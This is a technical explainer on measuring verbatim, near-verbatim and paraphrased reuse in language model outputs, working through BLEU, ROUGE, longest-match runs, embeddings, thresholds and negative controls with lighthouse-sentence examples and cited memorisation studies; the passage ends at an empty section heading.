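# Detecting copied and paraphrased text in language model outputs with overlap, embedding and question-answering metrics

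## What counts as reuse, and how a score becomes a detection

Language models sometimes produce text that closely resembles something a person has already written. Teachers, publishers, courts and the companies that train the models all have reasons to ask whether an output reuses a source text. A careful reader can answer that for one pair of texts, but researchers with thousands of pairs usually compute a similarity score, a number that rises as two texts grow more alike. Some scores count shared words and phrases. Others compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network uses to represent the meaning of a text. Newer scores use software to generate questions from the source and check whether the output answers them.

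The best-known word-overlap scores were designed to grade generated text. Researchers at IBM published BLEU in 2002 to grade machine translations against human ones, and Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004 to grade automatic summaries in much the same way. Both treat the reference text as a model answer, so a translation program that independently produces the reference's exact wording has done well, whereas flagging the same coincidence as copying would be a false accusation. Graders have long known that a good translation in different words can score badly. This is tolerable in an average over thousands of sentences, but in copy detection each such low score may be a missed copy.

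Four sentences give an idea of what a detector has to sort out.

- Source: "The old keeper climbed the tower at dusk and lit the lamp for the ships."
- Light edit: "The old keeper climbed the tower at night and lit the lamp for the boats."
- Paraphrase: "At nightfall the aged lighthouse man went up and switched on the light to guide vessels."
- Unrelated: "The old sailor crossed the harbour at dawn and hid the rope for the nets."

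Suppose a model wrote the light edit and the paraphrase with the source in its prompt, and wrote the last sentence without access to the source. A detector should surely flag the light edit. The paraphrase follows the source event by event but shares no nouns or verbs with it. A teacher looking for plagiarism would want to catch it, while an engineer who only wants to know whether a model recites its training data might not. The detector should not flag the last sentence, which describes a different man doing different things, even though its grammatical structure is almost identical to the source's.

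### Degrees of reuse

Verbatim reuse means the same words in the same order. Near-verbatim reuse is a long copied passage with a few words changed, added or dropped, and the *New York Times* supplied a famous case when it sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, print one of the newspaper's articles beside the output of OpenAI's GPT-4. Paragraph after paragraph matches, but GPT-4 has "yellow cabs" where the newspaper has "signature yellow cabs", and it skips a paragraph on what the city earned from selling taxi medallions. Smaller differences than these can defeat an exact-match test. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), a model's version of a passage differed from the original in hyphenation. The model gave the exact wording a probability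 of zero, and gave the versions within two token edits a combined probability of 0.643. (Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.)

A paraphrase gives the same content, point by point, in different words. Non-literal reuse departs further from the wording and takes the plot, characters, structure or ideas. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2024) tested for it in *COPYBENCH* by giving models the opening of a story, asking for an original continuation, and checking the result for events and characters from a well-known novel. One story by Meta's Llama 3 70B contained three events and five characters from the first Harry Potter book. A search for shared wording would have found little in that story besides the names.

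Shared facts are at the far end of the range, since two honest reports of an election will agree on the names, the date and the result even if neither reporter has read the other. Chen and colleagues treat a model's ability to answer questions about a book's facts as useful, and as something developers should preserve while reducing copying. But distinguishing a fact from an event takes judgement. That a boy learns he is a wizard could count as a copied event in a new story and as a correct answer in a quiz. Copyright law generally leaves facts free to use, while academic rules may still require a citation for them.

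### Two routes from source to output

A source text can reach an output because the model stored it during training in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, or because the text was in the prompt. Prompts often contain more than the user typed, since many systems first run a search and paste the pages they find into the prompt for the model to use in its answer. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) altered the internal activations of models during question answering and could push them towards either copying from the prompt or recalling from the weights. Copying was much easier to induce.

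Memorisation belongs to the first route. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, distinguishes it from extraction. A model has memorised a piece of training text if its weights hold that text, and extraction occurs when the model reproduces the text in its outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann use "extraction" only when a user sets out to obtain the copy, and "regurgitation" when a near-exact copy appears whatever the user intended.

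Users may never see text that a model has memorised, because companies put filters between the model and the public, as Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*. Even without a filter, a model may be unlikely to output much of what it has memorised. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, slid a window through *The Da Vinci Code*, gave Llama 3.1 70B 50 tokens at a time, and computed the probability that it would continue with the book's next 50. They compared these probabilities with those for a newer book by the same author, published too late to be in the model's training data. By that standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was near-certain to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. A low similarity score on a handful of outputs is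 therefore weak evidence that a model has not memorised a text.

A high overlap score does not establish that a model has memorized a text, because the words may have come from the prompt. This prompt leakage is easiest to see when the prompt is "Repeat after me" followed by a passage. Cooper and colleagues gave the open model OLMo 2 32B such prompts with 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and the model repeated both sets at equal rates. Each exact repetition would get a perfect overlap score without being evidence that the passage is stored in the model's weights.

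Running a model twice can help show whether an answer came from retrieved pages or from the model's weights. *RePCS* (2025) gives a model the same question with and without the retrieved pages and measures how much its word probabilities differ. If they barely differ, the pages had almost no influence and the answer most likely came from the weights. This isn't certain, because a very predictable answer would also come out the same both times. The test also requires access to the model, so it can't be run on a finished essay alone.

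### Comparing words and comparing meaning

Overlap scores are based on n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The source sentence about the keeper has fifteen words and so fourteen 2-grams, starting with "the old", "old keeper" and "keeper climbed". Two writers seldom share a long n-gram by accident, so a long match is good evidence of copying. However, long matches are easily lost, because changing one word changes every n-gram that contains it.

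Embeddings replace counting with geometry. A neural network turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, which one can picture as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings tend to get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries, and |a| is the length of the arrow a. Cosine similarity is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. The toy embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

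Overlap and embedding scores can differ widely on the same text. *IdeaLens* (2026) paraphrased outlines of 1,000 documents. The paraphrased outlines shared under 1% of their word 5-grams with the documents, so an overlap score would indicate almost no connection, but their cosine similarity to the documents was 0.76. Readers need the chance level, which was 0.26, to judge whether 0.76 is high.

### From a score to a detection

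To turn a score into a detection, somebody picks a threshold and flags every output that scores above it. Chen and colleagues count an output as literal copying when its ROUGE-L score against the novel's own next words exceeds 0.8, and as event copying when it shares more than five events with the novel. The score values themselves can also be chosen by hand. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (2026) includes a method in which a language model labels a pair of documents and a fixed table turns the labels into numbers: 1.0 for verbatim, 0.8 for paraphrase, 0.6 for summary, 0 for no plagiarism, and 0.5 when the answer contains no recognisable label. With a threshold of 0.7, paraphrases count as plagiarism and summaries don't. At 0.55 both count, and at 0.45 so do pairs for which the model gave no recognisable label.

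A threshold borrowed from another task needs particular care. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a test of how much training data a multilingual model would reproduce. The team gave the model the first half of each of 965 training documents and compared its continuation with the real one using ChrF++, a translation metric based largely on shared runs of characters. They flagged the 51 documents that scored above 45, because a score of about 45 marks low-quality but intelligible output in translation grading. That standard doesn't show how often a continuation would score as high without the model having memorized the document. The team therefore had good reason to inspect flagged texts by hand, which is the right way to use a borrowed threshold. One of these was an Estonian medical text that appeared five times in the training data, in addition to translations of it.

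Every threshold produces some mistakes. A false positive is a flagged text that is not reuse, and a miss is a case of reuse that slips under the threshold. Researchers describe the mistakes with three ratios:

- precision: the share of flagged texts that really are reuse;
- recall: the share of all real reuse that the detector flags;
- false-positive rate: the share of all innocent texts that the detector flags.

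Raising the threshold can lower the false-positive rate and recall, but it never raises either. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, which is a harmful mistake. If 20 of 1,000 essays are copies, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 18 of the copies and 49 of the 980 honest essays. Of the 67 students flagged, 49 did nothing wrong, so precision is about 27%. If 500 of the essays were copies, the same detector's precision would be about 95%.

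These ratios can't be interpreted without a test set whose right answers are known. Chen and colleagues had people read some of the stories and mark which events and characters appeared. Against those marks, the automatic check had an F1 score of 0.76 for events and 0.96 for characters. F1 combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. This supports the claim that the software can detect events in a story, but the human marks don't show whether five shared events is the right threshold for calling a story a copy.

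Often no one can label individual outputs as reuse, because no one knows how the model arrived at its wording. A negative control runs the same measurement where reuse is impossible, to show what score arises anyway. Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next ten exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones. The second figure estimates the false-positive rate, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation would occur even on text outside the training data.

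Controls can also set the threshold. The analyst chooses a tolerable false-positive rate α and scores N controls. The threshold is the K-th highest control score, where K is α(N + 1) rounded down. With 999 controls and a rate of 1%, that is the tenth-highest score. If a text of the same kind as the controls contains no reuse, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it scores above the threshold at most 1% of the time. With only 19 controls, K would be zero, and no score could support a claim at the 1% level. The guarantee no longer holds if the controls differ from the tested texts in length, format, origin or anything else that affects the score.

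This matters in litigation as well as research. Lemley and Cooper count more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. Current and prospective plaintiffs contacted Cooper hoping to cite a study of book memorisation that had no negative controls, and Cooper then criticised the study publicly.

### Known and unknown sources

Scoring a pair of texts requires already having the source. A newspaper that sues over its own articles has it, as did entrants to the 2025 plagiarism task at PAN, a long-running series of text forensics competitions. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (2025) describes how the organisers gave entrants pairs of source and plagiarised documents and asked them to match up the passages. The organisers later came to think this less useful because, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the exact boundaries of a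 plagiarised paragraph mean less once a model can paraphrase thoroughly.

The 2026 task no longer gave entrants the source. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, had language models merge two to four real scientific papers into a new one, then asked entrants to find the originals among 100,000 articles. This kind of search ranks candidates instead of flagging them, so the organisers used a different kind of recall, called recall at 10, which is the share of a document's true sources that appear in the top ten results. If three of four sources appear there, recall at 10 is 0.75.

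A threshold that works well for comparing one pair of texts can fail badly in a search. A detector that wrongly flags one innocent pair in a thousand would be excellent for a single comparison, but run against 100,000 articles, it would flag about a hundred false sources for each document. The PAN organisers knew that the true sources were in the collection because they had put those sources into the prompts. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) argues that outside a competition, the training data is opaque and a user can't reliably tell a synthesis of many texts from a paraphrase of one. When a search finds nothing, the model may have written something new, or the source may lie outside the collection.

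## BLEU and ROUGE: counting shared words and phrases

When the suspected source is available, the comparison that takes the least computation is to count the words and phrases it shares with the output. BLEU and ROUGE both turn these counts into a score between 0 and 1. The main difference is that BLEU divides the count by the length of the output, while ROUGE in its original form divides it by the length of the reference, which in copy detection is the source.

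### How BLEU works

Kishore Papineni, Salim Roukos, Todd Ward and Wei-Jing Zhu introduced the score in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2002). The first step is to list the output's n-grams, for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and work out what share of them also occur in the source. The precision for n-grams of length n is

p_n = Σ min(count in output, count in source) / Σ count in output

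where both sums run over the different n-grams in the output. Researchers call the "min" clipping, and it keeps a program from scoring well by repeating a common word. The source sentence about the lighthouse keeper contains "the" four times. An output that consisted of "the" fifteen times over would have a 1-gram precision of 15/15 without clipping and 4/15 with it.

The second step combines the four precisions in a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product. Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since a two-word output has perfect 1-gram and 2-gram precision if the source contains both words side by side. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, BP:

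BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c < r

Here c is the number of words in the output and r is the number in the source. A ten-word output compared with a fifteen-word source has a penalty of exp(−0.5), or about 0.61.

BLEU multiplies its n-gram precisions together, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. This rarely matters in translation grading, where graders pool the counts from a whole test set before dividing, and some 4-gram nearly always matches. Zeros are common in copy detection, where each output needs its own score because pooling would hide one copied passage among thousands of original ones.

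In another paper from the same year, Papineni (2002) evaluated BLEU by how well it predicted human opinions of translation quality. A good result on that test does not help determine whether an output with a BLEU score of 0.4 was copied.

### How ROUGE works

Chin-Yew Lin described ROUGE in *ROUGE: A Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries* (2004). ROUGE-N has the same numerator as BLEU's precision and a different denominator:

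ROUGE-N recall = Σ min(count in output, count in source) / Σ count in source

The sums now run over the n-grams of the source. Recall suits summaries because a grader wants to know how much of the reference summary the program included. Most software also reports precision P, which divides by the number of n-grams in the output, and combines it with recall R as F1 = 2PR/(P + R). When the two texts have the same length, all three numbers are equal.

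ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence, the most words that appear in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. A program finds its length by filling in a grid that has a row for each source word and a column for each output word. If a cell's two words match, its value is one more than that of the cell diagonally up and to the left. If they don't, it takes the larger of the values above it and to its left. The bottom right cell then holds the length L. With m words in the source and n in the output,

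recall = L/m, precision = L/n, F1 = 2L/(m + n)

### Scoring the lighthouse sentences

The light edit changes "dusk" to "night" and "ships" to "boats". Thirteen of its fifteen words match, in order, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 13/15, or 0.87. Longer phrases match less often, with eleven of fourteen 2-grams, nine of thirteen 3-grams and seven of twelve 4-grams matching. The product of the four precisions is 0.275, and its fourth root gives a BLEU-4 score of 0.72.

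The paraphrase has sixteen words and shares only four with the source: "at", "and" and two uses of "the". ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 4/(15 + 16), or 0.26. At most three of the four appear in the same order in both sentences, so ROUGE-L is 0.19. No 2-gram matches, so ROUGE-2 and BLEU-4 are zero.

The unrelated sentence about the sailor shares eight words with the source: four uses of "the", and "old", "at", "and" and "for". They come in the same order because the two sentences have the same grammatical structure, so ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are both 8/15, or 0.53. Two 2-grams match, "the old" and "for the", but no 3-gram does.

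| Score against the source | Light edit | Paraphrase | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.14 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.53 |
| BLEU-4, unsmoothed | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |

All four scores separate the light edit from the unrelated sentence, and those based on longer phrases separate them most. None of the scores can detect the paraphrase. The unrelated sentence scores higher than the paraphrase on every ROUGE score, so any threshold low enough to flag the paraphrase would also flag the unrelated sentence. Both sentences score zero on BLEU-4.

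Dropping function words or accepting synonyms doesn't help much. Without function words such as "the" and "at", the source has eight content words. The light edit keeps six of them and the unrelated sentence shares one ("old"), but the paraphrase still has none. Some variants of ROUGE accept synonyms. If a generous dictionary matches "aged" with "old", "nightfall" with "dusk", "light" with "lamp" and "vessels" with "ships", the paraphrase has eight matches and a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.52, still just below the unrelated sentence's 0.53.

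Translation causes the same problem. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Copyright Gap*, built 50,000 test cases to see whether models will repeat, extract, paraphrase or translate protected text shown to them in images. They list ROUGE as one possible measure of whether a model complies with copyright, along with cosine distance and refusal rate. ROUGE suits repetition and extraction, but a complete French translation of an English article shares little with it beyond names and numbers, so it would get about the same ROUGE score as a refusal.

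### Long answers and short sources

If a 1,000-word answer contains a 50-word source verbatim, recall is 1 because every word of the source appears in the answer. Precision is only 50/1,000, or 0.05, because clipping prevents the other 950 words from counting as matches. F1 is 2 × 0.05/1.05, or about 0.10, and BLEU-4 is about 0.05. A researcher would therefore detect the copy with recall but could easily miss it with F1 or BLEU.

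BLEU does worse in the reverse case, where the output is much shorter than the reference. If a model writes a 50-word answer by copying one paragraph of a 1,000-word article, and the researcher uses the whole article as the reference, precision is 1 and recall is 0.05. The brevity penalty is exp(1 − 1,000/50), or exp(−19), which is less than one in a hundred million, so the exact copy gets a BLEU score of practically zero.

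Using recall for long answers and precision for long sources doesn't always work, because recall rises with the length of the output whether or not the model has copied anything. Almost any 1,000-word story in English contains "at", "and", "for" and at least four uses of "the", which gives it a ROUGE-1 recall of 7/15, or 0.47, against the lighthouse sentence. If the story also contains "old", its recall matches that of the unrelated sentence. An unrelated output can therefore have high recall against a short source made of common words.

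A sliding window avoids much of this problem. The program cuts the answer into overlapping stretches as long as the source, scores each one and keeps the highest score. With a 50-word source and a 1,000-word answer there are 951 windows, and the one that lines up exactly with the copied passage scores 1 on every measure. To save time, researchers may move the window several words at a time, but this can skip the exact match. If the window moves 25 words at a time, the copied passage can start up to 12 words from the start of the nearest window. That window would contain only 38 of the 50 copied words and have a ROUGE-L score of about 0.76.

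Keeping the highest of 951 scores also makes a high score more likely by chance, as searching a large collection does, so the controls have to be scored over the same windows.

### Where the edits fall

If a model copies a 50-word passage exactly but replaces ten words with words found nowhere in the passage, forty words remain in the original order, so ROUGE-L is 40/50, or 0.80. Chen and colleagues count literal copying only above 0.8, so their test would just miss this copy. With nine replacements, the score would be 0.82 and the test would catch it. A reader would hardly notice the difference between the two copies.

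If a model copies a 50-word passage but replaces ten of the words, ROUGE-L is 0.80 wherever the replacements fall, while BLEU-4 depends on their positions. If the model replaces the last ten words, 37 of the 47 4-grams still match and BLEU-4 is 0.79. If it replaces every fifth word, only ten 4-grams still match and BLEU-4 drops to 0.46. Replacing every fourth word takes twelve replacements and leaves no 4-gram intact, so unsmoothed BLEU-4 is zero, although 38 of the 50 words are unchanged and ROUGE-L is 0.76.

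Rearrangement has the opposite effect. If the model copies all 50 words but swaps the two halves of the passage, it loses only the phrases that straddle the join. BLEU-4 is about 0.97, and ROUGE-1 is still 1. ROUGE-L falls to about 0.5, because a subsequence that follows the order of the source can include only one half. A researcher who expects copied sentences to appear in a different order therefore shouldn't rely on ROUGE-L alone.

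### Smoothing, tokenisation and software

Two programs can give different BLEU or ROUGE scores to the same pair of texts, and the differences are larger for short texts. One cause is smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small positive number so that the BLEU score doesn't fall to zero. According to the documentation in Hugging Face's copy of the BLEU code from NLTK, a popular Python toolkit, the function returns 0 if any one n-gram length has no matches, unless the user chooses a smoothing method.

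The choice of smoothing method matters a good deal for single sentences. Exponential smoothing counts the first n-gram length without a match as half a match, the next as a quarter and so on. This gives the paraphrase a BLEU-4 score of 0.03 and the unrelated sentence 0.09. Another common method adds one to the numerator and denominator of each fraction for n-grams longer than a single word, which gives scores of 0.09 and 0.16, respectively. The unrelated sentence scores higher with both methods, but changing the method alone almost triples the paraphrase's score.

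Tokenisation, the rule for cutting text into units, is another cause. The scores in the table above ignore punctuation. If the program counts the full stop as a sixteenth word, the light edit's ROUGE-1 score rises from 0.867 to 0.875 because there is one more match. Its BLEU-4 score falls from 0.72 to 0.69 because the added n-grams that contain both "boats" and the full stop do not match. A detector with a BLEU threshold of 0.7 would therefore flag the sentence only when punctuation is ignored.

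Machine translation researchers met this problem first. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) scored one system's translations under several common BLEU configurations. On a scale of 0 to 100, the German-to-English score was 31.2 with one way of splitting the text into tokens and 33.0 with another, a larger gap than many of the improvements papers reported. Ignoring capitalization raised the 33.0 to 34.2. Adding a second human reference translation raised an English-to-Finnish score from 22.04 to 25.25.

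One of Post's configurations replaced rare words with a single placeholder, which translation systems of the time often did because their vocabularies were small. Two different rare words then count as a match, and the English-to-Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. This is a particular problem for copy detection, because a shared rare word, such as an unusual surname, is among the better signs that one text depends on another, and after the replacement it scores the same as two different surnames.

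Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that does its own tokenisation, downloads the standard reference translations so that users can't alter them, and prints a line recording its settings. Adoption was slow and uneven. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers still compared their scores with ones copied from papers that used different text processing, and that some compared SacreBLEU scores without giving the recorded settings. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a fast way to compute sentence-level BLEU during training, still treats SacreBLEU as the standard for published results. In copy detection, users supply their own sources, so SacreBLEU can standardise the tokenisation but can't guarantee that two teams used the same reference.

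ROUGE has had similar problems. Max Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used it and found that most omitted settings needed to reproduce their scores, and that thousands relied on software that calculates scores incorrectly. Even correct software can give surprising scores. Google's rouge-score package for Python lowercases the text and by default replaces everything except a to z and digits with spaces, so "Café" becomes "caf". A passage in Greek or Chinese has nothing left to count, so even an exact copy scores zero.

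The same package has two versions of ROUGE-L. The first treats the whole text as a single sequence. The second, which follows Lin's method for summaries of several sentences, compares the texts line by line and combines the matches. If a model copies two paragraphs in the wrong order and each paragraph is on its own line, the second version gives a score of 1, while the first gives a much lower score.

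Many programs also offer stemming, which strips word endings so that "climbed" and "climbs" both become "climb". Suppose a model puts the lighthouse sentence into the present tense: "The old keeper climbs the tower at dusk and lights the lamp for the ships." ROUGE-1 is 13/15 without stemming and 14/15 with it, because "climbs" then matches "climbed" but "lights" still doesn't match the irregular "lit". Stemming can match some lightly edited words, but it doesn't help with the paraphrase, which uses different words.

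*References Matter* (2025) found that the ranking of summarisation systems by n-gram scores depends strongly on which human summary serves as the reference. The variation from changing references was often larger than the differences among leading models. Copy detection can have the same problem, even though there is usually only one suspected source, because that source may exist in several versions. A novel can have several editions, and dozens of newspapers can run the same news agency story, each with its own cuts. If the reference is a different version from the one the model saw, the editor's changes lower the score just as the model's own changes would.

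These differences are another reason not to reuse a threshold from another paper, since a score of 0.8 under one set of rules may correspond to 0.75 under another. Papers that report ROUGE or BLEU as evidence of copying should state the software and version, how it split the text, whether it stemmed words or smoothed scores, and whether the figure is precision, recall or F1.

### The measures in CoTaEval

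Some researchers report several scores together because each can miss copies that another would catch. In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) introduced CoTaEval, a benchmark for testing ways of stopping a model from reproducing particular texts. They gave models the opening of a news article or book passage and compared the continuation with the real one. In some tests the prompt also included the full text, and in others the model had been trained on the articles. They scored each continuation with eight measures, seven that compare wording and one that measures the cosine similarity between embeddings.

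The seven wording measures can be worked out for the lighthouse sentences:

| Measure | Light edit | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Longest match, in words | 7 | 2 |
| Longest match, in characters, without spaces or punctuation | 29 | 6 |
| Accumulated matches longer than three words | 13 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| Levenshtein distance, in characters | 9 | at most 28 |
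| Jaccard similarity of 3-grams (estimated by MinHash) | 0.53 | 0 |

Wei and colleagues call the first two longest common subsequences, the quantity behind ROUGE-L, but their printed examples fit a longest common run, with no gaps allowed. In one example, they report a length of zero for a model that refused to continue an article about the death of a baseball player. The refusal and the article both contain "the" and "a", so their longest common subsequence can't be empty. Even an unbroken run would be at least one word long, which suggests that their code also discards very short matches. These lengths therefore don't measure the same thing as ROUGE-L.

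Measuring the longest match in characters as well as words protects against differences in spacing. The news articles in CoTaEval have spaces in odd places, as in "nation 's coast". Wei and colleagues remove punctuation before splitting the text into words, which turns this into "nation s coast". If a model copies the phrase but prints "nation's", the result is "nations coast", and the word-level match breaks at the possessive. The character-level version also removes the spaces, so both become "nationscoast" and the match continues.

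Accumulated matches are useful when small changes break up a long copied passage. For a news story about a tropical storm, one model's longest match with the original was 18 words, but its matches of more than three words added up to 101. The total suggests that the model copied most of the passage rather than a single sentence. Shorter matches are excluded because a shared "the" is not evidence of copying. The total loses its meaning if a text is long and full of stock phrases, because phrases like "at the end of the day" also count.

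Wei and colleagues use ROUGE recall instead of F1 because the methods they test change how much a model writes. Recall has a fixed denominator, the length of the original continuation, so padding an answer can't lower the score. However, recall can fall when a model stops early, which makes a short verbatim copy look safer than a long one.

Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Turning "dusk" into "night" takes five, and "ships" into "boats" takes four, which gives the light edit a distance of nine. It is the only one of the seven on which a lower number means more similarity. It gives partial credit for a misspelling or a changed ending, whereas a word-based score treats the two words as unrelated. Its main weakness is that it can never be smaller than the difference in length between the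 texts, so an exact copy of 300 characters inside an answer of 6,000 has a distance of at least 5,700. Dividing by the length of the longer text makes scores easier to compare but still doesn't reveal the copy.

MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity between two texts' sets of 3-grams without comparing the full sets. Jaccard similarity is the number of 3-grams in both sets divided by the number in either. The source and the light edit have thirteen each and share nine, so their similarity is 9/(13 + 13 − 9), or 0.53. A hash function assigns each 3-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps only the smallest number from each text. The smallest number across both texts is equally likely to belong to any of the 3-grams, so the two minimums match with a probability equal to the Jaccard similarity. The fraction of matches across 128 hash functions estimates the similarity with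 a standard error of about 0.04 in this example.

The saving is trivial for two sentences but very large for millions of documents, because each document needs only a short list of numbers. Like BLEU, Jaccard similarity falls when a copied passage is inside a much longer answer. It is at most about 0.05 for the 50-word copy in 1,000 words.

To compare takedown methods, Wei and colleagues combine the eight measures into a win rate, the probability that a method beats another randomly chosen method on a randomly chosen measure and example. Because the win rate is relative, the 25.4% that Llama 2 7B scored with the news article in its prompt and no takedown method doesn't show how much of the article it reproduced. The win rate also depends mostly on wording, which seven of the eight measures compare. A method that turned every copied article into a close paraphrase would do well on those seven,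 and could have a high win rate even if the embedding measure showed that the content was still there.

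## Long matching runs: measuring verbatim and near-verbatim copying

The longest common run is the longest unbroken string of words that two texts share, whereas the subsequence behind ROUGE-L can skip words. A program can find the run with the same grid by putting a zero in each cell whose two words differ and taking the largest value in the grid. The light edit of the lighthouse sentence shares a run of seven words with the source, "the old keeper climbed the tower at", and the unrelated sentence shares a run of two. The light edit scores 3.5 times as high as the unrelated sentence on the run, but only 1.6 times as high on the subsequence.

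### Why length matters

This difference grows with the length of the texts. If two texts each contain "the" fifty times, they have a common subsequence of at least fifty words, even if their topics are unrelated. Many 1,000-word English articles contain "the" that often, and novels contain it thousands of times.

Long unbroken runs rarely arise by chance. Suppose that a random word from one text matches a random word from another 1% of the time, and that matches are independent. Two 1,000-word texts have about a million pairs of starting points, so we would expect about one chance run of three words, and a run of five words only once in 10,000 such comparisons. Two 100,000-word books have ten billion pairs, enough to expect one chance run of five words, so making both texts a hundred times longer adds only two words to the run expected by chance.

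Real English is less random than this, because writers use stock phrases and a language model favours likely words. A more realistic estimate is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token of a passage. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that gives every token a probability of 90% will produce a particular 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time, and a 100-token passage about 0.0027% of the time. With a probability of 50% per token, a 10-token passage appears about once in a thousand attempts and a 50-token passage about once in a quadrillion.

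Experiments show the same decline. When Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, the model reproduced 1.84% of ten-token endings from entries outside its training data. With 50-token endings, that rate fell to 0.04%, compared with 0.74% on training passages. The 0.04% came from a single match, which turned out to involve text the model had seen in training.

### The 50-token convention

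Researchers usually treat 50 tokens, or about 37 English words, as the shortest exact match that supports a claim of extraction. The number comes from a standard test of memorisation, in which a researcher gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage of training text and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, credit the test to 2022 and 2023 papers by Katherine Lee, Nicholas Carlini and their colleagues.

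Milad Nasr and colleagues used the same threshold in 2023, when they got ChatGPT to output training data. They couldn't see its training set, so they looked for runs of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in a large collection of likely training text. This search makes far more comparisons than the continuation test, because a match can start anywhere in either text. The extra comparisons would produce many chance matches with five-word runs, but chance matches of 50 tokens are so rare that this matters much less.

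Fifty tokens average 37 words in English prose, but they cover fewer words in a text full of unusual names or in a language that the tokeniser splits into small pieces. Papers should therefore give the length of a match in words as well as tokens. Long matches can also occur without copying when a passage is predictable, such as a list of consecutive numbers.

A long run can also show that wording came from an existing text without showing which one. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, a *Hunger Games* novel published after Meta had trained Llama 3.1, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so a model could reproduce those lines without having seen the novel. Cooper and colleagues removed such quotations before using the novel as a negative control. Anyone who compares an output with a single suspected source should check long matches for quotations too.

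### Joining runs across small gaps

Changing one word ends a run, so the longest common run can badly understate how much of a text was copied nearly verbatim. When Cooper and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B regenerate the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from its first few words, the result was so close to the book that they could add up the matching runs directly. The output of commercial chatbots tends to drift further from the original.

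In January 2026, a team at Stanford University published a scoring procedure that tolerates small gaps but still requires long matches. The team first removes differences of formatting by standardising quotation marks and dashes, putting everything in lower case and splitting the text at spaces. Punctuation stays attached to words, so "lamp," and "lamp" don't match. A program then takes five steps:

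1. Find the longest common run of the book and the output, then repeat the search in the text on either side of it until no matches remain. Each run is a block.
2. Join neighbouring blocks if the gap between them is at most two words in each text and the two gaps differ by at most one word.
3. Discard every block with fewer than 20 matched words.
4. Join the remaining blocks across gaps of up to ten words, if the two gaps differ by at most three.
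5. Discard every block with fewer than 100 matched words.

The score is the share of the book that survives:

near-verbatim recall = m / |B|

Here m is the total number of matched words in the remaining blocks and |B| is the number of words in the book. Words inside the gaps don't count towards m.

Suppose a model reproduces a 120-word passage from a 1,000-word story but changes the 61st word. Step 1 finds a block of 60 words and another of 59. The gap between them is one word in both texts, so step 2 joins them into a block of 119 matched words, which is long enough to pass steps 3 and 5. Near-verbatim recall is 119/1,000, or 11.9%. Without the joining steps, both blocks would be shorter than 100 words and recall would be zero.

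The positions of the edits matter here, as they do for BLEU. If the model copies 200 words but replaces every fifth one, step 2 joins the four-word blocks across the one-word gaps, and 160 words count. If the model instead replaces three words in a row out of every twenty, the gaps are too wide for step 2, and step 3 discards the 17-word blocks before step 4 can join them. Recall is then zero, although 85% of the words are unchanged and in their original order.

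The team tried several settings and concluded that looser ones would also have been reasonable, but they chose strict ones because they preferred missing some real copying to counting coincidental matches. A recall of 10% is therefore good evidence that the model reproduced at least about a tenth of the book, but a recall of zero is weak evidence that it reproduced nothing.

### How much of each book the models reproduced

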